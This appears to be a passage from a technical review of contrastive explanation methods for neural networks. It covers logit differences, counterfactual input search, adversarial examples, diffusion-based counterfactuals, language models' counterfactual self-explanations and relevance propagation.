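A network with K classes has K(K − 1)/2 pairs of classes, but their contrastive directions overlap heavily. Pick any class as a reference, say class K. The direction for any other pair is then a difference between two directions that involve the reference:

wᵢ − wⱼ = (wᵢ − w_K) − (wⱼ − w_K)

So K − 1 directions are enough to build all the others. If a network has three classes and a representation of 1,024 activations, its contrasts span at most 2 dimensions. The representation can change in the other 1,022 without affecting any contrast or probability. An ImageNet classifier with 1,000 classes and 2,048 activations has contrasts that span at most 999 dimensions, less than half of the total.

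The husky classifier has three activations but only three classes, so the activations can change along one direction, (1, −2, −2), without changing any difference between logits. This direction is orthogonal to both weight differences, (0, 2, −2) and (4, 2, 0). Suppose a second photo has activations of 1.75 for animal, 1.5 for collar and 1 for snow, compared with 2, 1 and 0.5 for the first. Its logits are 8.25, 7.25 and −1.75, each 0.25 higher than before, so the differences between them are the same. Attributions for the two photos would still differ, because they are calculated from the individual activations. The collar's contribution to the difference between husky and wolf changes from 2 to 3, and the snow's from −1 to −2.

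Language models are at the other extreme. Godey and Artzi (2026) point out in *Lost in Backpropagation* that a language model usually has far more tokens in its vocabulary than dimensions in its representation, which is unusual for a classifier. GPT-2's last layer, for example, turns 768 activations into 50,257 logits, so the limit of K − 1 no longer matters. Contrasts between tokens can span all 768 dimensions, so almost any change in the representation will affect the contrast between some pair of tokens, although each pair still uses only one dimension.

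An experiment on models that take both images and text suggests how much this matters. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, showed such models pictures of simple objects and asked whether a particular object was present, with a one-word reply. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that try to read a property of the picture from the model's internal numbers or its logits. One of the properties was the number of other objects in the picture, which the question never mentioned. For the model Qwen3-VL-8B, the average error of the probe was:

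| What the probe received | Average error (objects) |
|---|---|
| **Baseline** | 2.00 |
| **Logits of "yes" and "no"** | 1.78 |
| **Top 30 to 40 logits** | 1.51 |
| **Top 500 or so logits** | 0.84 |
| **Activations of the best layer** | 0.60 |

The comparison between "yes" and "no" contains hardly any of this information, though the model has it and much of it reaches the other logits. A probe can show that information is available, but not that the model uses it.

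The dimensions also differ greatly in how much they affect the logits. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes about a dozen directions in GPT-2's last representation that have almost no effect on any logit, and a group of neurons whose output goes almost entirely into these directions. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) reports similar features in Gemma 2 2B. Switching off one pair made the probabilities more uneven, as if the model had become more confident.

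The likely reason is a normalisation step just before the last layer, which rescales the representation to a standard size. Activity in a direction with no effect of its own still adds to the representation's size, so rescaling shrinks everything else, including every logit difference. If rescaling halved the logit difference between husky and wolf, husky would be 1.6 times as probable as wolf instead of 2.7 times. When Sun and colleagues kept the scaling fixed, most of the effect on the probabilities disappeared. The rule that orthogonal directions don't matter therefore holds only for the representation after normalisation.

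### A planted marker and word overlap

Jacovi and colleagues also tested their approach on a task with three classes. The model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). RoBERTa-large, trained on the MultiNLI dataset, got about 90% of these decisions right.

To check the method, the researchers trained new versions of the model on data with a planted marker. In one version, every hypothesis that followed from its premise began with "Indeed," and all the others began with "Though,". This marker separates entailment from the other two classes but does not help choose between contradiction and neutral. If the method works, the marker should be the most important word whenever entailment is the fact or the foil, and not otherwise. This result occurred in 98% of tests, and in 97% and 96%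 when the researchers marked one of the other classes instead. In the version that marked entailment, masking the marker changed the comparisons with entailment by 0.02 and 0.10 on average, and the comparison between contradiction and neutral by less than 0.004.

They then looked at whether all the content words of the hypothesis also occur in the premise, a clue that models are known to pick up from this kind of data. Such overlap often goes with entailment, but "the box is on the lid" has the same words as "the lid is on the box" and contradicts it. They removed information about overlap from the last representation and measured δ for entailment predictions. It was 0.433 with neutral as the foil and only 0.006 with contradiction. So overlap seems to count against neutral while supporting entailment and contradiction about equally. Someone who asked only why the model predicted entailment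 rather than contradiction would hardly learn that overlap played a role.

These two numbers are less reliable than the marker results. To remove a concept, Jacovi and colleagues used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier to detect the concept, deletes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats this until no classifier succeeds. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) showed in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* that this can also remove a lot of other information. When they used INLP to remove grammatical relations from the language model BERT, its accuracy at predicting words fell from 94% to 9%, but deleting the same number of random directions lowered it to 5%. With a more precise method, accuracy fell to 79%, while random deletions had almost no effect.

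Overlap is a yes-or-no property, so INLP probably needs far fewer deletions to remove it than to remove 41 grammatical relations. General damage also wouldn't easily explain why one comparison changed a lot and the other only a little. However, the model labelled only 6% of the examples with overlap as neutral, so a classifier can detect overlap partly from the direction that separates neutral from entailment. Deleting that direction would weaken the contrast with neutral even if the model didn't use overlap itself. The marker test doesn't rule this out, because it masked words and did not use INLP.

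Jacovi and colleagues caution that if removing a concept from the last representation has no effect, this shows only that the last layer did not use it, and an earlier layer may have. Negation seems to be such a case. Words like "not" in the hypothesis tend to push models towards contradiction, but removing the concept at the last layer gave inconclusive results. So the researchers rewrote 180 hypotheses by hand, for example changing "A man is moving on the water" to "A man is not sitting still on the water". The meaning stayed the same, but the model shifted towards contradiction, by 0.195 relative to entailment and 0.051 relative to neutral. The negation affected the output, although the researchers suspected that it was no longer detectable as a concept in the last layer.

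### Keeping the shared evidence in view

When a method explains classes one at a time, shared features can make the explanations almost identical. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (Herdt and Otero Baguer, 2025) explains a class by showing six small photo patches that represent the features the network relies on most. The patches for Alaskan malamutes and Siberian huskies looked almost the same. When the researchers joined the six malamute patches into one image, the network gave it a 37% probability of being an Eskimo dog, 16% a husky and only 14% a malamute. Using patches chosen to separate malamutes from huskies raised the probability of malamute to 50%.

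An explanation can also show the shared evidence next to the contrast. In *Contrastive Concept Importance*, Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026) extracted ten concepts for a class, each a direction in a late layer of an image network, and reported separately how each concept affects the fact's logit and the foil's. They compared beagles with English foxhounds, two breeds the network often confuses. Several important concepts raised both logits, so their effects partly cancelled in the contrast. More of the same concepts clearly favoured beagle when the foil was the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confuses with beagles less often.

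Like other single-logit attributions, these separate effects could change without any change in the probabilities. Visser and colleagues also measured the contrast between dogs as a group and all other classes, which does not have this problem. When they altered the two concepts that mattered most for telling beagles from foxhounds, this contrast also changed considerably. Even the concepts that do most to separate two similar breeds may therefore be largely evidence for dogs in general. A feature can be both shared and contrastive. If its weights were 5 for husky and 3 for wolf, for instance, most of its effect would cancel and the rest would favour husky.

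### Shared between classes or reused across inputs

A class-shared feature supports the fact and the foil equally. A reused feature is an internal one that the network relies on for many different inputs. Of these two properties, only being class-shared depends on which two classes one compares.

The features that Sun and colleagues studied illustrate the difference. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which should be active at a time. Some features were active on 10% to 50% of all tokens. One of them, near the end of Gemma 2 2B, was active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens whose logits it affected most began with the letter R. The model evidently reuses this feature often. It should help explain why the model wrote "red" rather than "blue", but it will largely cancel if the foil is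 "round". Another feature was active on only 0.6% of tokens, but it would be roughly class-shared for "bread" and "brown" because it mostly affected tokens beginning with "br".

Subtracting one logit from another thus removes features that both classes share, whether or not the network reuses them. A feature's absence from a contrastive explanation is weak evidence of how often the network relies on it. Determining whether a feature in one explanation is reused requires examining other inputs.

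### Is leaving out common causes a fault?

Removing shared causes is arguably the whole purpose of a contrast. In Lipton's example, a fire needed both oxygen and a spark, but normally only the spark explains it. Jacovi and colleagues make the same point about hiring. A candidate's application is one of the causes of the decision to hire them, but rejecting them would also have required an application, so it doesn't help explain why the company hired them rather than turning them down.

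Leaving out the common causes can also reveal a cause that they would otherwise obscure. Among the biographies, 9% of the paralegals and 62% of the attorneys were men. When Jacovi and colleagues removed information about gender, again with INLP, the comparison between these two professions changed by 0.804, the largest change for any pair. The next largest was 0.225. Paralegals and attorneys both work in law, so an explanation of "paralegal" alone might consist mostly of legal vocabulary. The contrast leaves out what the two professions share, which makes it much easier to notice that the model relies on gender.

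This defence works for someone who wants to know why the network chose one class over another, but it is weaker for someone who wants to know how the network works. An engineer who designs a system to put out fires by displacing oxygen cannot treat oxygen as a background condition. Similarly, someone studying how a network recognises animals needs the feature that the comparison of husky and wolf removes. Changing the foil to car brings this feature back, but not the steps that produced it. Wang and Wang note that the classes have separate weights only in the last layer and share the features and parameters of all earlier layers. Most of the network's computation is therefore a common cause of every logit, and understanding it requires methods for studying the earlier layers.

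## Changing the input until the prediction changes

One can also edit the husky photo until the network labels it "wolf" and then look at what changed, instead of dividing up a logit difference. The new label is measured directly rather than approximated. But countless edits turn "husky" into "wolf", including replacing the entire photo with one of a wolf. An edit is informative only if it leaves out changes that made no difference to the label, and the methods for finding counterfactual inputs differ mainly in how they try to ensure this.

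### The smallest edit

Most methods start from the same optimisation problem. Write x for the original input, x′ for the edited one and f for the class that the network chooses:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = foil

where d measures the distance between the two inputs. A program usually turns the condition into a penalty that applies while the fact is still ahead, adds the distance, and minimises the sum by gradient descent. This resembles training, except that the parameters stay fixed and the input changes.

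The answer depends on the choice of distance d. Suppose we could directly edit the three activations of the husky photo (animal 2, collar 1, snow 0.5). The husky score exceeds the wolf score by 2 × collar − 2 × snow, which is 1. If d is the sum of the absolute changes (the L1 distance), the smallest edits that produce a tie are lowering the collar by 0.5, raising the snow by 0.5, or any mixture of the two that adds up to 0.5. If d is the Euclidean distance, the smallest edit lowers the collar by 0.25 and raises the snow by 0.25. This removes exactly the projection of the representation onto the husky–wolf direction, and a slightly larger step changes the label to "wolf".

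The best-known proposal of this kind, by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, appeared in a law journal. Its aim, according to Browne and Swift's *Semantics and explanation* (2020), was to give people a usable explanation of decisions made about them. In the proposal's example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused the loan because their income was £30,000 and would have granted it at £45,000. Wachter and colleagues suggested measuring changes to the input with the L1 distance, which favours changing few features. They divided each change by the feature's typical spread so that pounds and years become comparable.

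### What must be present and what must be absent

Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, built the Contrastive Explanations Method (CEM) around a distinction from medicine. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia. If the patient has no sputum or chills, a doctor will probably diagnose flu. The symptoms that support the diagnosis are pertinent positives, and the absent symptoms that would have changed it are pertinent negatives.

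CEM looks for both in separate searches. Its simplest application is to handwritten digits, drawn in white on black, where a pixel value of zero means that nothing is there. To find a pertinent negative, the program may only add brightness. Write x₀ for the image, t for the fact and δ for the added brightness. The program minimises

c · max{zₜ(x₀ + δ) − maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ(x₀ + δ), −κ} + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x₀ + δ − AE(x₀ + δ)‖₂²

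The first term depends on the fact's lead over its strongest rival in the edited image. It falls as the rival catches up and stops falling once the rival is ahead by κ. The constant c sets the term's weight.

The second term sums the absolute pixel changes and the third sums their squares. Both keep the edit small, and the second also pushes most of the changes to exactly zero. The last term measures plausibility using an autoencoder, AE, which is a network trained to compress and reconstruct digit images. It reconstructs digit-like images well and strange ones badly, so a large reconstruction error indicates an implausible edit.

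The search begins with δ = 0. At each step, the program follows the gradient of the other terms, then moves every pixel's change towards zero by a fixed amount, which reduces the smallest changes to zero. It then clips the result to the allowed range. The program keeps the smallest edit it finds that changes the label.

For a pertinent positive, δ is instead a part of the original digit, shown alone on black. The first term becomes

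c · max{maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ(δ) − zₜ(δ), −κ}

so the program now looks for the smallest part that still gets the original label.

Dhurandhar and colleagues give the example of a 3 classified by a network that is 99.4% accurate. The pertinent positive is a set of pixels that looks like a 3 by itself. The pertinent negative is a short horizontal line at the top, which would turn the digit into a 5. The explanation is that the network chose 3 because those strokes are present and that line is absent. Only the absence of the line is specific to the contrast with 5, since a pertinent positive can include strokes that both digits share. The pertinent positive is also sufficient only on a black background, whereas a sufficient reason in the strict sense fixes the prediction whatever the other features are.

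CEM does not let the user choose the foil. The first term uses the score of the strongest rival class, so the search moves towards whichever class is easiest to reach. Replacing that score with the score of a chosen class would fix this, but it creates a new problem when there are more than two classes, as the car example below shows.

### Editing attributes, patches and words

In a colour photo, no pixel value stands for "nothing there", so it is unclear what adding something means. Luss, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions*, define addition through attributes such as glasses or a moustache. For each attribute i, a function gᵢ scores how strongly an image shows it. The objective for the pertinent negative then includes

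γ Σᵢ max{gᵢ(x₀) − gᵢ(x′), 0} + β Σᵢ |gᵢ(x′)|

The first sum grows whenever the edit weakens an attribute that was already there, and the second penalizes adding many new ones. The explanation can then name an attribute instead of highlighting pixels. But for photos of faces, the functions are trained classifiers, so the names are only as reliable as those classifiers.

Goyal and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, take the new material from a real photo of the foil class. Their program compares the grids of activations that a late layer computes for a husky photo and a wolf photo. It tries replacing each cell of the husky grid with each cell of the wolf grid, keeps the swap that raises the score for "wolf" most, and repeats this until the label changes. If the first swap puts the wolf's muzzle where the husky's was, the muzzle is the single difference between these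 two photos that raises the score most. With another wolf photo, it might be the ears.

For text, MiCE (Minimal Contrastive Editing, 2021) by Ross, Marasović and Peters uses a language model as an editor, so the edits read naturally. They first train the editor to fill gaps in a text given the text's label. To explain a prediction, MiCE blanks out the words with the largest gradients, has the editor fill the gaps given the foil's label, and searches for the smallest share of blanked words that changes the prediction.

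### The same formula as an attack

An adversarial example is an input altered, often imperceptibly, to make a network misclassify it. Researchers have computed such examples since 2014 by looking for the smallest change that produces a different label. Browne and Swift point out that searching for a counterfactual input is the same optimisation problem. They ask why the result counts as an explanation in one field and as evidence of a defect in the other.

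Wachter and colleagues had noticed the overlap between counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples, and offered two ways to distinguish them. First, they argued that work on adversarial examples used unsuitable distance measures, which spread tiny changes over many pixels. Browne and Swift reply that limiting the change to a few features does not distinguish them either, citing experiments in which altering a single pixel made a network misclassify most images. Second, Wachter and colleagues argued that adversarial images do not belong to any possible world. Browne and Swift note that such images still fool networks after being printed and photographed, and that manipulated images are a normal part of the world.

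They attribute the difference to the meaning of what is edited. An applicant understands "income" and a critic can object to it, which isn't true of the redness of one pixel, even though both are mathematically entries in a list of numbers. They conclude that the same computation could explain image networks if it edited meaningful features inside them. In their invented example, a network would have labelled a picture "car" instead of "building" if a neuron that responds to hubcaps had been more active.

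The formal point is hard to dispute. If changing one pixel turns "husky" into "wolf", that is a fact about the network, and arguably an important one. A method that rejects the edit because people can't make sense of it will therefore give a picture of the network that is easier to understand but perhaps less accurate.

### Searching among natural images

Researchers usually respond by allowing only edits that lead to natural-looking inputs. A generative model can provide such inputs by turning a short list of numbers z, called a latent code, into an image that resembles its training images, so small changes to z tend to produce recognisable changes such as a thicker stroke or a darker eye.

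Feghahati, Shelton and colleagues, in *CDeepEx*, first find a code z₀ whose image closely matches the input, and keep the small remaining difference so that they can add it back later. They then solve

minimise ‖z − z₀‖² subject to: fact and foil equally probable, every other class less probable

The explanation is the difference between the original and the new image. For a 4 with 9 as the foil, it shows that the gap at the top of the digit would have to close.

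Without the condition on the other classes, an edit can change the prediction to a third class, as the three-feature classifier illustrates. With car as the foil, the smallest edit by Euclidean distance that ties husky and car lowers the animal activation from 2 to 0 and the collar activation from 1 to 0. Husky and car then both have a logit of 0, but wolf has a logit of 1 because of the snow, so the classifier predicts wolf and the edit reveals little about cars. The earlier method xGEMs had no such condition, and in Feghahati and colleagues' comparison, a third class typically had the highest score after the edit.

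More recent methods use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. To edit a photo, a program adds noise and then removes it in small steps, using the classifier's gradient at each step to steer the result towards the foil. But classifiers normally learn from clean images, so the program needs a clean version at every step. DiME, an early method of this kind, fully denoises the image each time, which is slow. FastDiME makes a quick but rough estimate of the clean image instead.

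*FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the noise at a single level and uses a network that predicts the clean image in one step. It makes up to 15 corrections, only in areas where the classifier's gradient is large, and stops when the foil's probability reaches 0.85. The table shows its results for switching the label "smiling" on photos of celebrities. FID measures realism by comparing the edited photos with real ones, and lower scores are better.

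| Method | Realism score (FID) | Other attributes changed | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DiME** | 3.17 | 3.72 | 97.2% |
| **ACE (L1)** | 1.27 | 2.94 | 97.6% |
| **FastDiME** | 4.18 | 3.12 | 99.0% |
| **MaskDiME** | 0.71 | 2.78 | 100% |
| **FiRe** | 0.69 | 1.71 | 100% |

FiRe also took about a third as long as MaskDiME, processing 1,000 photos in 6.4 minutes. On chest X-rays, where the task was to remove a pacemaker that the classifier relied on, FiRe changed every label and had a better realism score than MaskDiME (17.4 against 22.0, where lower is better).

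All five methods change nearly every label, so the rate of label changes no longer distinguishes them. It also doesn't show whether the edits are meaningful. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* that a natural-looking image can still be an adversarial example, because a network's output can fluctuate erratically even between natural images. Their method, the smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE), trains a smoother copy of the classifier and follows the copy's gradient, while checking the label with the original classifier.

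A later comparison suggests that the worry is justified. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) used a non-adversarial flip rate, which is meant to exclude adversarial label changes. Its synthetic task was to judge the brightness of a square, which in training nearly always went with the brightness of the background. The rate was 1% for ACE, 7% for FastDiME and 8% for DiME, but 92% for SCE. On a task about hair colour in real photos, DiME reached 20% and ACE 25%. The classifiers and tasks differ from those in the smile experiment, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they show that a high rate of changed labels may mean little.

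Bender, Kunz and colleagues warn that a meaningless edit can score well on this measure if it also fools the other models used to compute the score. They put more weight on a practical test, in which they fine-tune a faulty classifier on the counterfactuals and measure the gain in accuracy on balanced data. On this test, DiME scored 69% on the square task despite its low flip rate, compared with 91% for SCE. A few good counterfactuals may have been enough because the procedure first filters out unsuitable ones.

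Their own method, DiDAE, comes close to what Browne and Swift had asked for. It converts a photo into the representation of a large pretrained network and moves this representation along one direction from a dictionary, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder, stopping at the edge of the range that occurs in real data. A diffusion model then turns the result back into a photo. Because DiDAE needs no gradients, it made about 48 counterfactuals per second on the square task, compared with 0.02 for SCE. Its non-adversarial flip rate was 82% and its gain 77%, so its counterfactuals were faster to make but somewhat lower in quality on that task.

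### How much comes from the generator?

A generative model determines which edits are possible, so an explanation built with it may partly describe the generator instead of the classifier. For example, when CEM searched without the autoencoder, a small part of the tail of one handwritten 2 was enough for the network to classify the image as a 2. With the autoencoder, the pertinent positive had a thicker tail and much more of the curve, at the same level of confidence. Dhurandhar and colleagues consider the second version easier to interpret, but the first is better evidence of how little of the digit was enough for that classification.

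Feghahati and colleagues tested whether their explanations depended on the classifier. They trained a digit network without any 8s, then gradually added some, and saved versions that recognised 0%, 30%, 60% and 99% of 8s. They used the same generator to explain why each version did not classify a digit as an 8. The suggested changes looked more like an 8 as the network recognised more 8s. In another test, two clothing classifiers, ResNet101 and VGG16, were both 92% accurate, but adding one sleeve was enough to change ResNet101's prediction from trousers to coat, while VGG16 required both sleeves. Only the classifier varied in each test, so the differences in the explanations must come from it.

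The generator can also add features of its own training data to the explanations. When Feghahati and colleagues explained a face classifier with a generator trained on a different dataset, in which every face sits inside an oval frame, a faint oval appeared in the explanations. An oval is easy to recognise as an artefact, but a generator trained mostly on images of blonde women with light eyes might lighten the eyes whenever it lightens the hair, and that would be hard to notice.

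This possibility bears on their most striking result. They trained a network to tell blonde women from dark-haired women and dark-haired men, and CDeepEx highlighted the eyes more than the hair. To check this, they changed the eyes by hand in a photo of a dark-haired woman. Lightening them raised the probability of "blonde", so the explanation was not just an artefact of the generator. But the plotted probabilities moved by only a few percentage points, which only weakly supports their conclusion that the network had learned eye colour and not hair colour.

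The details of the search also affect which parts of the image change. Zeng and colleagues compared several versions of their method using the same smile classifier and the same network for predicting clean images. When the noise level fell step by step, the edits spread to the hair and background. With a fixed noise level, they were concentrated around the mouth, and adding a mask confined them further. Each version changed at least 90% of the labels. Someone who saw only the edits made with falling noise might conclude that the classifier relies on hair, which the masked edits alone would give no reason to suspect.

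The search can also miss a cue that the generator is unable to produce. Feghahati and colleagues added a small grey square to the corner of every 8 in the training data, and the network came to rely on the square so heavily that it recognised only 5% of 8s without it. CDeepEx revealed the problem by generating the square. If the generator's training images had contained no such squares, the search could hardly have found this cue.

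Two recent proposals avoid the separation between classifier and generator by changing the classifier. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, build the classifier into the diffusion model, with a layer of named concepts that users can switch on and off. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) trains models so that their own counterfactuals are plausible. Both are options for building a new system, but neither explains a network already in use.

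### Many valid answers

Even a perfect generator would leave a choice between edits. The edited husky photo could have a fainter collar or more snow, and both answers are correct. The set of features changed in each edit is a contrastive reason, and an input can have very many such reasons. Most programs report the one that requires the smallest change under their distance measure.

Dhurandhar and colleagues tested CEM on fraud detection with a set of invoices, one of which was labeled medium risk. The vendor was registered with the company, but the goods were of a risky type. CEM explained the label by the vendor's absence from lists of forbidden parties, since being on such a list would have made the risk high. CEM compared medium risk with high risk rather than low because reaching high risk required a smaller change. The explanation therefore doesn't tell a vendor how to get the invoice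 to low risk.

An edit that the explanation leaves out can be more important than the one it shows. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues give the example of a classifier that changes its answer from "blond" to "not blond" either when the hair gets darker or when the person gets a beard. The second edit shows that the classifier uses signs of gender to judge hair colour. A user who sees only the first, expected edit has no reason to distrust the classifier. Feghahati and colleagues concede that their method has the same limitation, since a sensible edit does not prove that everything is right, even though a bad edit proves that something is wrong.

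SCE therefore looks for several counterfactuals. After finding one, it blocks the changes used there, so the next search has to find different ones. In the comparison on the square task, its diversity score was 73%, with a standard deviation of 42 points between runs, while DiME and FastDiME scored below 1%. There may also be few distinct edits to find, since Bender, Herrmann and colleagues usually got only one or two per photo.

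A single counterfactual can also mislead people about inputs that nobody has tested, because it only establishes the prediction at one point. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives the example of a loan applicant who learns that working more hours would have changed the decision. With a random forest, a common type of model that combines many decision trees, working even longer can bring back the refusal, although the applicant would naturally assume it does no harm.

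### Language models that edit their own inputs

With a language model, one can skip the search and ask the model which change to the input would have changed its answer. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) checks these replies exactly, using three small prediction tasks with two to four features each. In one, the model estimates from a person's age and education whether they earn more than $50,000. The tasks have fewer than 2,000 possible inputs, so the researchers could ask the model about every one and find the smallest edit that actually changes its answer.

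They tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's reasoning model o3. When asked just for a counterfactual, the models nearly always gave one that changed the prediction, but the edit was usually far larger than necessary. When o3 was asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, in 46% of cases it gave the correct but almost useless answer of the largest house in the data, with the most floors, bedrooms and bathrooms. On average, the models found the smallest edit in 2.9% of cases.

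When asked for the smallest edit, the models tended to make changes that were too small. On the income task, the share of counterfactuals that changed the prediction fell from 97% to 36%. The models found the exact minimum more often, but still in only 15% of cases across the three tasks. A user who trusted one of the failed edits would hold a false belief about the model.

Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause. Llama 3.3 70B's answers were stable enough to predict, since 91% of its failed edits still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. The reasoning models could also compare distances almost perfectly. But they seemed to make no attempt to predict their own answers. No such attempt appeared in 30 reasoning traces from a DeepSeek model, which often referred to the classifier as if it were another system. Instructing the model to predict its own answers raised the share of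 successful edits only from 21% to 23%. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) had also reported, in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, that models often disagree with their own counterfactuals.

A more recent study, *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026), seems more positive. Ten Llama and Qwen models edited film reviews and pairs of sentences so that their own classification would change. The smallest models succeeded in 4% to 51% of cases and the largest in 87% to 94%, depending on the task and the model family. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

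These results are compatible with those of Mayne and colleagues, because Kalyvas and colleagues measured how close an edit stayed to the original text, not how close it came to the smallest edit that would have worked. In the sample exchange in their prompts, a review calls a film dull, predictable and unengaging, and the edited version reverses all three criticisms. Such an edit would change any competent classifier's answer, but it doesn't show which criticism mattered. A high success rate may therefore reflect a model's skill at writing the opposite review more than its knowledge of its own decisions. A useful control would test whether models are better at changing their own predictions than another model's.

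Kalyvas and colleagues also prompted the models to list the decisive words first and then edit only those. This usually made the edits smaller and brought them closer to the words human annotators had marked as evidence. Compared with the plain prompt, it raised the success rate in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and task and lowered it in the other 9, which included every task with the three largest Qwen models. For those models, the explanations looked better to people but described the model's behaviour less well.

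*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tries to train a model to predict, from a transcript of its own behaviour, whether a proposed change to the input would alter what it does. A more capable model runs the experiments that produce the training data, so an improvement could reflect knowledge copied from that model instead of better self-prediction. The paper also acknowledges that these yes-or-no predictions have little use on their own, since one can run the changed input and see the result. The larger hope is that the model will learn to suggest causes nobody had thought of testing.

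## Comparisons inside the network, layer by layer

Counterfactual inputs are evidence about which outputs a network gives, but not about how its layers produce them. To find that out, researchers have to look at the activations, and preferably change them.

### Two networks with the same answers

Two tiny networks each take inputs a and b, which are either 0 or 1, and output 1 if exactly one input is 1. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

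Comparing network: ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

Counting network: ReLU(a + b) − 2 ReLU(a + b − 1)

The comparing network subtracts each input from the other, so it responds when they differ. The counting network adds the inputs and cancels the result if the total is two. The table shows the values of the two ReLU units in each network.

| Inputs (a, b) | Comparing network's units | Counting network's units | Output of both |
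|---|---|---|---|
| **0, 0** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| **1, 0** | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| **0, 1** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| **1, 1** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 0 |

Suppose someone asks why the output for (1, 0) is 1 rather than 0. Both networks have the same counterfactual inputs, since switching a off or switching b on changes the output to 0 in each. The two networks also respond identically when an input is erased. However, the counting network's units have the same values for (1, 0) and (0, 1), so its output step, unlike the comparing network's, has no information about which input was on.

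Fractional inputs would distinguish the two networks, since for a = b = 0.5 the comparing network outputs 0 and the counting network outputs 1. But they aren't always possible. For example, someone typing a prompt for a language model can only enter whole tokens.

### Attributions that ignore the layers on purpose

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed that attributions should not depend on how a network computes its outputs. If two networks give equal outputs for all inputs, every input feature should get the same attribution in both. They called this requirement implementation invariance. It doesn't apply to the comparing and counting networks, which disagree about fractions, but it does apply to the comparing network and this rewritten version, as long as a and b are not negative:

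2 ReLU(a − b) − a + b

This equals a − b if a is larger and b − a if b is larger, as in the comparing network. For a = 3 and b = 1, both versions output 2, and gradient × input attributes 3 to a and −1 to b in both. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) with the positive-weights rule gives different results. In the comparing network, a receives all 2 points. In the rewritten version, the three terms contribute 4, −3 and 1. The rule leaves out the −3 and divides the 2 points in proportion to the other two terms, so a receives 1.6 and b 0.4.

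Sundararajan and colleagues defend the axiom by pointing out that attribution means assigning credit for an output to the inputs, which doesn't involve the implementation. Training can also produce different parameters for the same function because of, say, its random starting values, and they don't want explanations to vary for such reasons. This is a good argument if the explanation is about the function. But as *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) spells out, the axiom requires attributions to ignore every aspect of the implementation, so a method that satisfies it can't show how the layers work. Sundararajan and colleagues note that they have not addressed the logic a network uses.

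LRP violates the axiom, so its results depend on the layers, but they don't necessarily describe the layers well. In the rewritten network, b raises the output through one term and lowers it by twice as much through another, so a small increase in b lowers the output. LRP counts only the first effect and gives b a positive score.

### Why relevance can lose track of the last layers

The positive-weights rule has a more serious problem in deep networks. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) used a test that other researchers had proposed the year before. It replaces a trained network's parameters with random ones, starting from the last layer. This changes the predictions, so a heat map that explains them should change too. But the maps from LRP with this rule, and from several related methods, stayed almost the same even after many layers had been randomised.

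The explanation is mathematical. With the positive-weights rule, moving the relevance back by one layer means multiplying it by a matrix Z that has no negative entries. The map is therefore

R = Z₁Z₂…Zₙ v

where v is the relevance at the output. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of the form cγᵀ, where c and γ are fixed lists of numbers. Multiplying this by v gives (γ · v)c, which is the same map c times a single number. Heat maps are usually rescaled before display, so this number makes no visible difference either.

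The relevance for two different scores can become nearly identical as it is traced back through the layers. Suppose every layer has two units, A and B. At each step back, A passes 70% of its relevance to the earlier A and 30% to the earlier B, while B passes 40% to A and 60% to B. The husky score starts with all its relevance on A, and the wolf score with all of it on B. After one step, A has 70% of the husky relevance and 40% of the wolf relevance. After three steps it has 58% and 56%, and after five it has 57.2% and 57.0%. The two distributions keep getting closer because each step mixes the shares. Negative shares can prevent this by pushing the distributions apart.

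In tests on 200 ImageNet photos, the affected methods gave nearly identical maps for the correct class and a random class. For a photo of a cat and a dog, LRP's maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" differed very little. Gu and colleagues had seen the same problem with zebras and elephants and attributed it to the active units, but Sixt and colleagues reject that explanation. They also found that contrastive LRP does not solve the problem, because it subtracts one map from another after both have lost most of the information from the later layers.

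Some backward methods don't converge in this way, including gradients and the version of LRP that keeps negative weights, which is equivalent to gradient × input in simple ReLU networks. DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a reference input, also passed the tests because it lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. Sixt and colleagues add that maps ignoring the later layers can still be useful where local details are enough, as in detecting signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans.

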